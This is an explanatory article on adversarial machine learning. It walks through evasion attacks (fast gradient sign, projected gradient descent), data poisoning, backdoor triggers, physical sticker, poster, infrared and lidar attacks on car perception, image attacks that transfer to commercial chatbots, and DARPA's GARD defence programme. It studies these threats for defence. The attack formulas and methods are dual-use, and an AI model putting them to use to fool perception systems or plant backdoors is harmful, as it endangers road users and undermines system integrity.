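# Deceiving AI systems with adversarial attacks, spoofing and data poisoning: the research, its defence funding and its practical reach

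## How machine-learning models can be deceived

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A machine-learning model bases its decisions on statistical patterns in its training examples. An attacker who knows or can guess those patterns can build inputs that lead the model to a wrong answer, and one who has access to the training examples can change the patterns the model learns.

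Efforts to deceive machine-learning models predate the current wave of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates early work on fooling spam filters to 2004. The first known attack through training data followed in 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute deceptive inputs for neural networks, and research then grew rapidly. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

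Defence and intelligence agencies pay for much of this research. In the United States the main sponsors are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military technology, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. Both serve users whose opponents have strong reasons to fool AI systems. Hava Siegelmann, then a DARPA programme manager, complained in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that "we've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities inherent in ML platforms". Many of the known attacks have worked only in a laboratory, however, so their existence does not show how far they affect systems in daily use.

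### Where an attacker can reach a classifier

A camera over a depot gate might use software that sorts passing vehicles into cars and trucks. To build the software, engineers collect thousands of photographs and label each one as a car or a truck. The software's model receives a photograph as a long list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. It combines these numbers using adjustable weights to produce a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

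At first the weights are useless. A formula called the loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The training procedure works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. After many passes through the photographs the loss is low, and the engineers freeze the weights, save them in a file and install it at the gate, after which the model only makes predictions.

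An attacker can tamper with the photographs and labels before training, or with the model file and the code that produces it. Once the camera is running, the attacker can put something misleading in front of the lens, or alter the digital image between lens and model if they have access to the network. The early stages are more exposed than they seem, because many developers collect training images from the internet and download ready-made models from strangers.

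### Evasion, spoofing, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack deceives a trained model through the inputs it receives in use. For example, an attacker might paint a truck with blotches computed to make recognition software label it a car, while a guard still sees a truck. The altered input is called an adversarial example. If the attacker prints the pattern on a sheet and sticks it to the door, the sheet is an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that misleads a vision model when it is in view. Distance, glare and rain can spoil such patterns, so one that works on a digital image may fail on the road.

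Spoofing means presenting a fake object or signal to a sensor so that the system takes it for the real thing. An attacker might wheel a plywood truck up to a gate, or hold a life-size photograph of a truck in front of the camera. The classifier answers "truck", which is a fair description of the picture, but nothing in the system checks whether a real truck is there. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) distinguishes this kind of attack from an adversarial example, using face recognition. Showing the camera a stored photograph of an authorised person is a replay, whereas an adversarial example would be subtle markings on a face that a human would still recognise correctly but the machine would take for someone else.

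In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from to change what it learns. For example, someone with access to a depot's training photos could add a few hundred pictures of trucks labelled "car". Depending on the pictures chosen, the model becomes bad at everything or fails only on one type of truck. Often the attacker can supply pictures but cannot choose their labels, because somebody else assigns them. Researchers call this "clean-label" poisoning. It usually takes more samples, but it is the more realistic threat.

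A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker might, for example, add training photographs of trucks with a small yellow square on the bumper, all labelled "car". The trained model classifies ordinary trucks correctly and passes its acceptance tests, but it classifies any truck with the yellow square as a car. IARPA calls a backdoor a trojan. Its *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes a model that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but classifies anyone with a particular military patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal surroundings, or people would notice the odd behaviour.

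A backdoor trigger, such as a yellow square, and an adversarial patch may look alike on a bumper, but they work for different reasons. The patch exploits patterns already present in a model trained without tampering, so the attacker has to compute its design. The trigger can be almost anything, because the attacker chooses it before training and the model learns to respond to it.

### How NIST sorts the attacks

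Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The possible goals are to make the system useless (an availability breakdown), to get wrong answers that suit the attacker (an integrity violation) or to extract secrets (a privacy compromise). Deception mostly involves integrity violations. The four attacks at the depot fit these categories as follows.

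| Attack | What the attacker must control | Place in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input at the time of use, or merely the ability to send queries | Integrity violation after deployment |
| Spoofing | Whatever stands in front of the sensor | No heading of its own; real cases appear under evasion |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data, with or without the labels | Availability or integrity violation during training |
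| Backdoor | Training data and the later input; alternatively the source code or the model itself | A kind of poisoning |

NIST has no separate heading for spoofing, which is its largest departure from ordinary usage. It lists as real-world evasion attacks more than 80,000 attempts, in the second half of 2020, to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a company that verifies benefit claimants for US states. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. Most security engineers would call that spoofing, and the distinction matters in practice because a sensor that detects masks does nothing against a computed pattern on a real face.

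In the NIST taxonomy, "evasion" includes making a model report something that is not there, although the word suggests only hiding, because an attacker may push the answer towards any class. NIST also uses "testing data" to mean whatever the model receives once it is running, whereas to an engineer testing happens before release.

In the taxonomy, "poisoning" includes not only bad data but also model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's weights directly. IARPA's article incorrectly treats "trojan", "backdoor" and "data poisoning" as synonyms. A backdoor can exist without any poisoned data if the attacker edits the model file, and plenty of poisoning involves no trigger. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and picked up so much abuse from users that the company withdrew it in under a day. NIST counts this as one of the few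 documented poisonings of a live system. Its other examples, attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, also hit systems that kept learning from public submissions.

### Computing an evasion attack

Training changes the weights to push the loss down. Evasion uses the same machinery with the roles switched: the weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the image to push the loss up. Write x for the image, y for its correct label and L for the model's loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem in a form that most of the field has adopted, here with d for the change and e for its limit:

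maximise L(x + d, y) over d, subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every input i

The limit e, the attacker's budget, caps how much the value of any single pixel may change. A small limit keeps the altered image looking close to the original to a human. As written, the attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker will accept any wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) defines a targeted attack as one where the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and so lowers the loss for that class instead.

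Checking every possible change is out of the question. The gradient offers a short cut, because it gives for each pixel the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed looking only at whether each of these rates is positive or negative, and moving every pixel by the full budget in the direction that hurts:

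x′ = x + e · sign(∇L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method takes one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as a single training step on one image.

A linear model shows why such tiny changes can matter. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs and the weights have an average absolute size of 0.1. The attacker moves each input by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds an average of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, so together they add 1.0. That is enough to change the answer if the decision boundary was half a point above the original score. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.03. In general, the attack shifts the score by e × m × n, where e is the size of the change to each input, m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs.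 The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even when the change to each one stays the same. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. The changes left a visible haze, but people could still read the digits. A neural network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the images altered in this way wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

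From these results they argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network is roughly linear between a normal image and its adversarial version. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the network's output had more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The method still works, but the sum over 1,000 inputs is best read as proof that small changes can add up, and is a poor guide to what happens inside a deep network.

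If the network bends, one big step in a straight line will often miss. The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + a · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here a is a step size smaller than e, and "clip" keeps each pixel within e of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step. They compared methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The single-step method halved the model's accuracy even when e was two levels, the smallest value they tried, but was little more effective as e rose to 32. A repeated version that aimed for the class to which the model gave the lowest probability made most of the model's correct answers wrong while the changes were still small.

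Mądry and colleagues call the repeated form projected gradient descent, and asked whether a cleverer attacker could do much better. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They took this to suggest that an attacker who relies on gradients will seldom find a change that causes much higher loss than the ones this method finds. The evidence is experimental and comes from two sets of small images, and they concede that isolated points with higher loss may exist. Only a mathematical proof can rule out every successful change within the budget, and provable defences aim to supply one.

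### Moving a threshold with two bad points

A simpler hypothetical device at the depot can illustrate poisoning. It gives each vehicle one suspicion score. Its training data contain eight benign vehicles with an average score of 2 and a group of hostile vehicles with an average of 10. The device sets its threshold midway between the two averages, at 6, and stops any vehicle that scores higher.

The attacker adds two records to the benign data, each with a score of 22. The benign average is now (8 × 2 + 2 × 22) / 10 = 6, so the cutoff, midway between 6 and 10, rises from 6 to 8. A hostile vehicle that scores 7 would have been stopped before but now gets through unaltered. An evasion attacker would have had to change the vehicle to get its score below 6.

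The example favours the attacker in two ways. First, it assumes that no one checks for outliers. The two poisoned records are labelled benign but score more than twice the hostile average, so a simple search would remove them. Second, the attacker controls a fifth of the benign data. With 8,000 genuine records instead of eight, the same two points would move the threshold from 6 to only about 6.003. An attacker who relies on shifting an average therefore needs either to control a large share of the data or to target a victim who collects little of it.

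A routine accuracy check might also detect the attack, because every vehicle scoring between 6 and 8 now passes. For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues consider indiscriminate poisoning usually detectable, but they describe poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases as notoriously hard to defend against. A backdoor is even harder to notice because it does not change accuracy on ordinary vehicles, so defenders have to search the model for an unknown trigger.

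### What the attacker can see

The gradient methods rely on white-box access, in which the attacker can see the model's inner workings. Few outsiders have this access, and engineers use white-box attacks mainly to test how a system would perform against the best-informed opponent. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access falls in between. For example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its weights.

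Some black-box systems return a confidence score with each answer. By changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes, an attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing it. Other systems return only the final label, so the attacker has to test inputs near the boundary where the label changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against a classifier. A website may not notice that many, but the owner of a military sensor will not let an attacker query it at all.

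An attacker who cannot query the target has to rely on transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works on another. The attacker downloads or trains a substitute model, usually called a surrogate, computes adversarial examples on it with white-box access, and tries them on the target. This works because models trained for similar tasks tend to draw similar boundaries between classes, but attacks lose some effectiveness when transferred. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the most robust network built by Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and over 64% against transferred ones. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes two attacks on the vision models that steer robots. The success of these attacks fell by about 20% and 30% when the attacker moved from grey-box access to commercial black-box models.

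Attacks computed on open models have quickly become better at deceiving commercial chatbots that can read images. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on 1,000 pairs of pictures. The attack altered the first picture in each pair, by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, so that a chatbot would describe the second. It computed the changes on three open image encoders, the components that turn pictures into numbers. It succeeded on 44.5% of pairs against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 76.8% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while four older methods scored 1% or less on the same models. Letting the chatbot reason at length before answering made almost no difference, presumably because the attack takes effect when the model first encodes the image.

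Transfer can be fragile. In the same experiments, using one surrogate instead of three cut success against GPT-5.4 to 6%. Slightly blurring the images first cut it to 3%, whereas ordinary JPEG compression hardly helped. However, blurring is a defence only against an attacker who does not expect it. One who does could include the blur in the computation. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues cite a team that broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, and they regard any defence that has not faced one as untested.

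In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report the highest recent success rates. They covered up parts of an image, recorded how an open model's description changed, and concentrated their alterations on the regions that mattered most. The resulting images fooled commercial models up to 93% of the time, even though the researchers didn't query those models while making the images. When they studied the target model's own descriptions, the best rate was 97%. If both figures hold up, withholding access to a chatbot does very little to protect it against this kind of attack.

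### What a success rate measures

All these percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. The definition does not specify who judges this. Yuan and colleagues had another chatbot rate, from 0 to 1, how closely the victim model's description matched the picture the attacker had in mind, and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. They also published results for other cut-offs. Against GPT-5.4, the same attack succeeded in 75.4% of attempts with a cut-off of 0.3, 26.8% with 0.7 and 3.8% with 0.9. At 0.3 a vaguely related description counts as a success, while at 0.9 it must mean nearly the same thing as a description of the intended picture.

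An attack's reported success rate also depends on how tries are counted. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a paper could accurately report either figure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons to a drug trial that compares one group's two-year survival with another's three-year survival. They study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse, but their two conditions for a valid comparison apply to any attack. The rates must estimate the same thing, with the same goals, attacker resources and rule for counting repeated tries, and the person or system judging success must be accurate.

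Few published figures meet both conditions, so it is hard to say whether models are becoming safer. An earlier transfer attack, M-Attack, was published with "over 90% success rate" in the paper's title, for OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it succeeded 23.4% of the time against GPT-5.4. Newer models may resist the attack better, or the later test may have been stricter. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested one attack against two successive versions of Claude. The attack succeeded 76.5% of the time against the newer version, 4.7, and 69.2% against 4.6. Rates from the same experiment, like these, are much stronger evidence than rates from different papers.

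### How a funded programme runs

DARPA and IARPA run their research as programmes with a fixed term and a manager who defines the problem. GARD, DARPA's programme on defences against deceptive inputs, started in the usual way. In February 2019 the agency published the problem and three objectives, and held a Proposers Day where interested groups could question the manager. It then issued a broad agency announcement, which is a public call for proposals on a stated research problem. The companies, laboratories and universities that win contracts are called performers, and a separate team tests their work. In TrojAI, IARPA's programme on detecting hidden backdoors, the performers included SRI International and Peraton Labs, while NIST, Sandia National Laboratories and two other institutions built the test data and measured the results on a public leaderboard. When a programme ends, the agency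 hands the tools to a military service or an intelligence agency, or releases software and data for anyone to use. A programme that meets every research target can still fail at this step if no user has the money or staff to take the work on.

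## Altered road signs and commercial cars

In 2017 a group of American computer scientists put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The picture spread well beyond computer science, and DARPA later used the example to justify its GARD programme. The experiment tested a research classifier, not a production car. Researchers took several more years to find out how well such attacks work on production cars, which depends heavily on what a car's software does between one video frame and the next.

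### The stop-sign experiment

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) built the road-sign classifier they attacked in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, so they had full white-box access to it. It was a small network, trained to recognise 17 kinds of American road sign, and it labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They computed a sticker pattern to change its output from "stop" to "speed limit 45", printed it, and stuck it on a real stop sign.

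In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The classifier classified it as "speed limit 45" every time, though sometimes narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, it assigned a probability of 37% to the speed limit sign and 31% to the stop sign. A second design, made to look like graffiti, worked in only two-thirds of the positions.

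For the road test, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at no more than 20 mph. They ran every tenth video frame through the classifier. The stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames, while the classifier read an unaltered sign correctly in every frame tested. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, a similar pattern succeeded in 80% of the laboratory positions and 87.5% of the road frames.

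Before each test the researchers cropped the image by hand, which helped the attack because the sign filled the frame just as it had when they computed the pattern. With a partly random crop, the success rate averaged 70% against the first classifier and 60% against the second. A car's images aren't cropped by hand, so it needs a detector, which is a model that both finds and names signs in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the early altered signs did not work on detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied with an improved version that fooled YOLO, a popular detector.

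Funding for the research came mainly from civilian sources. The researchers thank the US National Science Foundation, the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations and several university centres, and list no defence agency.

Their method still works on newer research models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which four modern networks were shown photographs, taken from four distances, of a 35 mph sign with two printed bars on it. The networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. A new training method raised that to 12, but the sample is tiny, the camera was never more than five metres away, and the attack was not redesigned to defeat the new training.

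### Making a pattern survive the camera

The fast gradient sign method and related attacks change every pixel of one fixed image by a small amount, but an attacker has almost none of that control over the images a car's camera records on the road. The sign's distance and angle change from frame to frame, and the light changes with the weather and time of day. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background. Very faint changes are lost in the camera's noise, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour the attack requires.

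Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a remedy that most physical attacks now use. The attacker simulates many views of the object and looks for a single pattern that works on average across all of them. As before, x is the original image, d the change and L the model's loss. Let y* be the class the attacker wants, and t a random transformation that might rotate, shrink or darken the image or add noise. The problem is then:

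minimise over d: average over t of [ L(t(x + d), y*) + λ · D(t(x + d), t(x)) ]

D measures how different the altered and original objects look in each view, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives that difference. Athalye and colleagues call the method expectation over transformation.

Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the attacker estimates it from random samples. At each step, the program draws a new batch of views, works out how the pattern should change to lower the loss for each one, and adjusts the pattern slightly in the average of those directions.

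Suppose an attack averages its loss over three views: head-on, from the left and from the right. Pattern A has a loss of 0.1 head-on but 3.0 from either side, which averages about 2.0. Pattern B has a loss of 0.8 in all three. An attack computed on the head-on image alone would produce A. With the usual logarithmic loss, A gives the attacker's class a probability of 90% from the front but only 5% from the sides, so it would fail as soon as the car moved off the centre line. Averaging leads to B, which gives the attacker's class a probability of 45% from every view, and that is often higher than the probability of any other class.

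A pattern that has to work over a wider range of views generally needs a larger change, which makes it more visible. Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs, each under 1,000 random transformations, and the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a computed pattern on its shell. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier identified it as a rifle 82 times and as a turtle twice. It classified a printed baseball as an espresso, as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs.

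Eykholt and colleagues used the same idea with three changes to suit road signs. They mixed simulated views with real photographs of the sign, on the grounds that simulation misses some physical effects. They confined the pattern to patches shaped like graffiti, which people expect to see on a sign. They first ran the computation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured few changes, and put the patches where the changes clustered. Finally, they added a penalty for unprintable colours. For each colour in the pattern, this penalty is the product of that colour's distances from every colour the printer can make, so it is zero for a printable colour and grows as the colour moves away from the printer's range.

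### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful adversarial attack on a commercial system. Its altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition under real driving conditions, and the researchers did not need access to the model's internals. This single result did not show how common the weakness was.

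Wang and colleagues ran the first large-scale test of whether published academic attacks work on the sign recognition in commercial vehicles. They presented the results at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but success on one system did not carry over to others. Overall success rates were much lower than the researchers had expected from the earlier papers.

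The researchers traced much of the shortfall to a design they call spatial memorisation, which is common in commercial cars. Once the car has recognised a sign, the system stores it for that stretch of road, even if the camera loses sight of it a moment later. Earlier papers had mostly measured the share of video frames in which an attack worked, which can be badly misleading for a car with this kind of memory.

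Suppose a car sees a stop sign in 11 frames as it approaches, and an attack succeeds in 84.8% of frames, as the stickers did in 2017. Assume for simplicity that the frames are independent and that the car reads the sign correctly whenever the attack fails. If the car takes a majority vote among frames, as Eykholt and colleagues expected, the attack would succeed about 99.7% of the time. If one correct reading is enough for the car to remember the sign, the attack has to succeed in all 11 frames, which has a probability of 0.848 to the power of 11, or about 16%.

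The memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that does not exist. Even if the fake works in only 47.8% of frames, the chance that it works at least once in 11 frames is over 99.9%. That figure assumes that frames are independent and that one reading is enough. In practice, an attack that fails at 10 metres will probably fail at 9 as well, and a car may require more than one reading before it accepts a sign. Even so, memory makes fake signs easier to plant and real ones harder to hide. Wang and colleagues built new success measures that account for memory and used them to re-examine the older attacks. Some of the results contradicted claims in the original papers.

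### Whether newer attacks close the gap

The best evidence that such attacks work on commercial cars comes from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or a logo to people but that a detector identifies as road signs. They drove production cars from two leading brands past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each scenario, while an experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign on 97% of the runs. After each run, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign detected on one run would not be counted again on the next.

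This is a much stronger result than a high score on a research model, because the researchers had no access to the cars' software. They designed the posters using an open detector and relied on the attack transferring to the cars. An older method that adjusts individual pixels had scored 98.6% on the model it was built for, but only 0.5% to 20.4% on seven others. The new posters averaged 82.7% across all eight models. Ma and colleagues think the older method fits one model too closely, whereas the image generator produces shapes and colours that many models associate with a sign.

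However, an attack counted as successful if a symbol appeared on a screen, even if the car did not brake. One of the two cars could not recognise stop signs, the best-known target in the field. The posters were also less discreet than the word "stealthy" suggests. Although only 21% of the 121 people surveyed took the image for a real sign, just 41% thought it was something they might see in daily life.

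Most other recent attacks have not yet been tested on a production car. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined their patches to the rim of the sign, where drivers seldom look, and reached success rates of up to 90% on research networks. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, shone an infrared torch through a printed film to project a pattern onto the sign that is invisible to people but visible to many cameras. The equipment costs less than $50. They report success rates of up to 100% and tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h, also against research models. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a spinning infrared display that an attacker can reprogram or switch off, so the sign looks normal between attacks.

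Both infrared methods work only on cameras that let infrared light through. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many cars have such cameras, because a filter costs money and makes it harder for the camera to see in the dark. They reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among others. Computing their attack pattern also requires the target model's confidence scores. They suggest that an attacker might get these through a car's debug interface, which requires much more access than a passer-by would have.

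### Projected objects and false laser returns

Spoofing produced some of the earliest striking results on commercial cars. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested the driver-assistance systems of a Tesla Model X, using two generations of its hardware, and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit. Both systems treated flat projected images as real objects. When the researchers inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for half a second, a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The shortest exposures that worked were 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*.

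The Tesla had read the sign correctly but did not check whether it applied to the road. *bAdvertisement* (2022) showed that a printed sign can cause the same error. Its researchers hid a speed limit sign in a lottery advertisement and stuck the print on the back of a car, and a Mobileye 630 PRO in the car behind accepted the sign as genuine. The paper also includes a picture of a Tesla mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light, so this type of error can happen without an attacker.

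Depth sensors ought to detect flat fakes. Lidar, the best-known type, fires laser pulses and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, and the sensor records an object 30 metres away. An attacker with a laser can send a false echo at the right moment to make the sensor record a point where there is nothing. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of such attacks, describes how researchers record the echoes from a real object with a lidar of the same model and play them back. The playback must be closely synchronised with the target sensor's scan, and security features in newer sensors make it much harder to inject a chosen pattern.

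Removing an object is easier in one respect, because the attacker does not need to synchronise with the sensor and can simply flood it with rapid pulses that drown out the genuine echoes. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) developed a version that works even on lidars that mark their own pulses to reject foreign ones. They also built a system that tracks a moving vehicle and keeps the laser aimed at its sensor. Aiming had been the main obstacle to attacks at realistic speeds and distances. They tested the removal attack on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at night on a closed private road with a licensed driver at the wheel. They kept to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities.

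Other groups have looked for cheaper or subtler methods. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that ordinary flat mirrors can redirect the laser beams so that an obstacle appears or a real one vanishes, and that the false readings made Autoware drive hazardously. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attacked the way a vehicle works out its position from successive laser scans. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in cities and indoors, where the vehicle can check its position against many walls and corners. Theirs succeeded there by coordinating the shape and movement of the false points. They also found a defence, which compares the movement estimated from the laser scans with readings from motion sensors such as the accelerometer, which a roadside laser cannot alter.

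### From a wrong label to a crash

A wrong label does harm only if the rest of the vehicle acts on it. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes what must happen before a lidar attack that hides an object can make the planning software cause a collision. The lidar has to miss the object, and the software that merges the sensor data has to favor the lidar over the cameras. The object must then stay undetected, without much interruption, while the vehicle is close to a moving target.

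Ma and colleagues measured part of this chain in a simulator. A virtual car stopped for their fake stop-sign poster in all ten runs, but never for the three older fakes they tested. The detector recognised one of the older fakes only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision, whereas the new poster worked from 30 metres. An attack with a good average score may therefore be harmless if it succeeds only in the last few metres.

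A car can also check signs against a map. If the map gives a limit of 80 km/h, a sign that reads 20 is suspect. Zimmer and colleagues reply that maps are often missing or out of date on new roads and at construction sites, and that a car faced with a contradiction will probably brake. The second point is plausible, but only when the false sign shows too low a limit. A car that obeys the lower of the two limits will slow down for a false 20 and ignore a false 120. Cautious rules like this protect against the scenario that made the 2017 stickers famous, in which a car speeds through a junction, but they make needless braking more likely. The Tesla that stopped for a billboard suggests that needless braking is the more realistic danger.

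Adding sensors helps, but less than one might hope. *SoK* (2026), a later review, notes that each added sensor is another thing to attack, and that nobody has comprehensively tested attacks on combined sensors in real traffic. The driver is also a safeguard, because in most cars with sign recognition a person is still responsible for the speed and can see that the "sign" is a poster. This protection is weaker when the car brakes hard by itself, since the driver behind has to react as well, and it is absent in a driverless taxi.

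A vandal who wants cars to run a stop sign can unscrew it, which fools human drivers too and requires no knowledge of neural networks. This is a good reason to doubt that attackers would bother with the original stickers. It applies less to posters and projections, which touch no official sign and could affect automated cars without affecting human drivers. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could put such a pattern on a T-shirt or the back of a van.

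An attack that nearly always fails can still cause harm if enough cars encounter it. If a road carries 20,000 cars a day and 5% of them have software that a roadside poster can fool, 1,000 vulnerable cars pass the poster daily. If one in a thousand of those brakes sharply, the poster causes one emergency stop a day, and an attacker can print more posters. A test of ten or twenty drives would almost certainly miss a failure that rare. Cars with the same software are also likely to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas human drivers' lapses are mostly unrelated. A manufacturer that finds the fault can correct the whole fleet with an update, but a phantom that appears on a billboard for half a second leaves very little evidence.

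## GARD: DARPA's programme on defences against deceptive inputs

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a DARPA research programme that ran from 2019 to 2024 and aimed to protect machine-learning models from deceptive inputs. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) described a self-driving car that accelerates through an altered stop sign, and warned that such attacks were "applicable to virtually any ML application". GARD produced testing software that people still use, but it did not produce a general guarantee of robustness. The guarantees that mathematicians can offer are much narrower than the programme's name suggests.

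### What DARPA asked for

In its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA wrote that researchers had proposed dozens of defences but attackers kept finding ways round them, and that some theoretical work suggested deep networks would always be vulnerable. DARPA thought part of the problem was that researchers built each defence against one known attack. It refused to fund more work of that kind and asked for defences against broad classes of attack, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and realistic tests.

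Some teams would work on theory and defences, and another would build the system for testing them. No organisation could do both, so none would evaluate its own defences. Every defence team had to protect models that classify still images and models for either audio or video. The work was to last 48 months. The teams would deal with single sensors in the first year, several sensors of one kind in the next 18 months, and combinations such as video and sound in the last 18. Each phase would include at least one test with physical objects.

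DARPA also set numerical targets. The main one is the share of lost accuracy that a defence restores:

share restored = (M − P) / (N − P)

N is the undefended model's accuracy without an attack, P is its accuracy under attack, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10% and a defence raises it to 50%, the defence has restored (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or half, of the lost accuracy. DARPA wanted this fraction to be more than 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

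A further target was the ratio of the accuracy restored by each new defence to that restored by an existing one. If the existing defence had brought accuracy back to 30% in this example, the ratio would have been 2. DARPA wanted a ratio of 3 for images by the end of the programme. For sound and video it wanted 100, which is possible only if the existing defence restores less than 1% of the loss.

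DARPA regarded GARD as basic research, so it ruled out attacks on military systems and work on military data. It also told the teams to rely on published attacks and not to develop new ones, though the evaluation team could adapt published attacks to its test scenarios and add others as they appeared. The restriction on new attacks kept DARPA from paying for new ways to break AI systems, but it was hard to reconcile with the need to test each defence against an attack designed to beat it.

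### Performers and money

Hava Siegelmann, who drew up the programme, left DARPA before the research began. Bruce Draper, a computer-vision professor from Colorado State University, took over. In an interview for Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said the programme had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the algorithms. Most of the work on testing went to IBM, Two Six Technologies (a contractor) and MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government).

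Intel led one of the defence teams, with the Georgia Institute of Technology, under a four-year contract. A University of Maryland team received $3.1 million, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. The team's goals included proving mathematically that certain attacks could not succeed. Google's researchers worked with DARPA's teams on new algorithms and wrote tutorials on testing defences properly.

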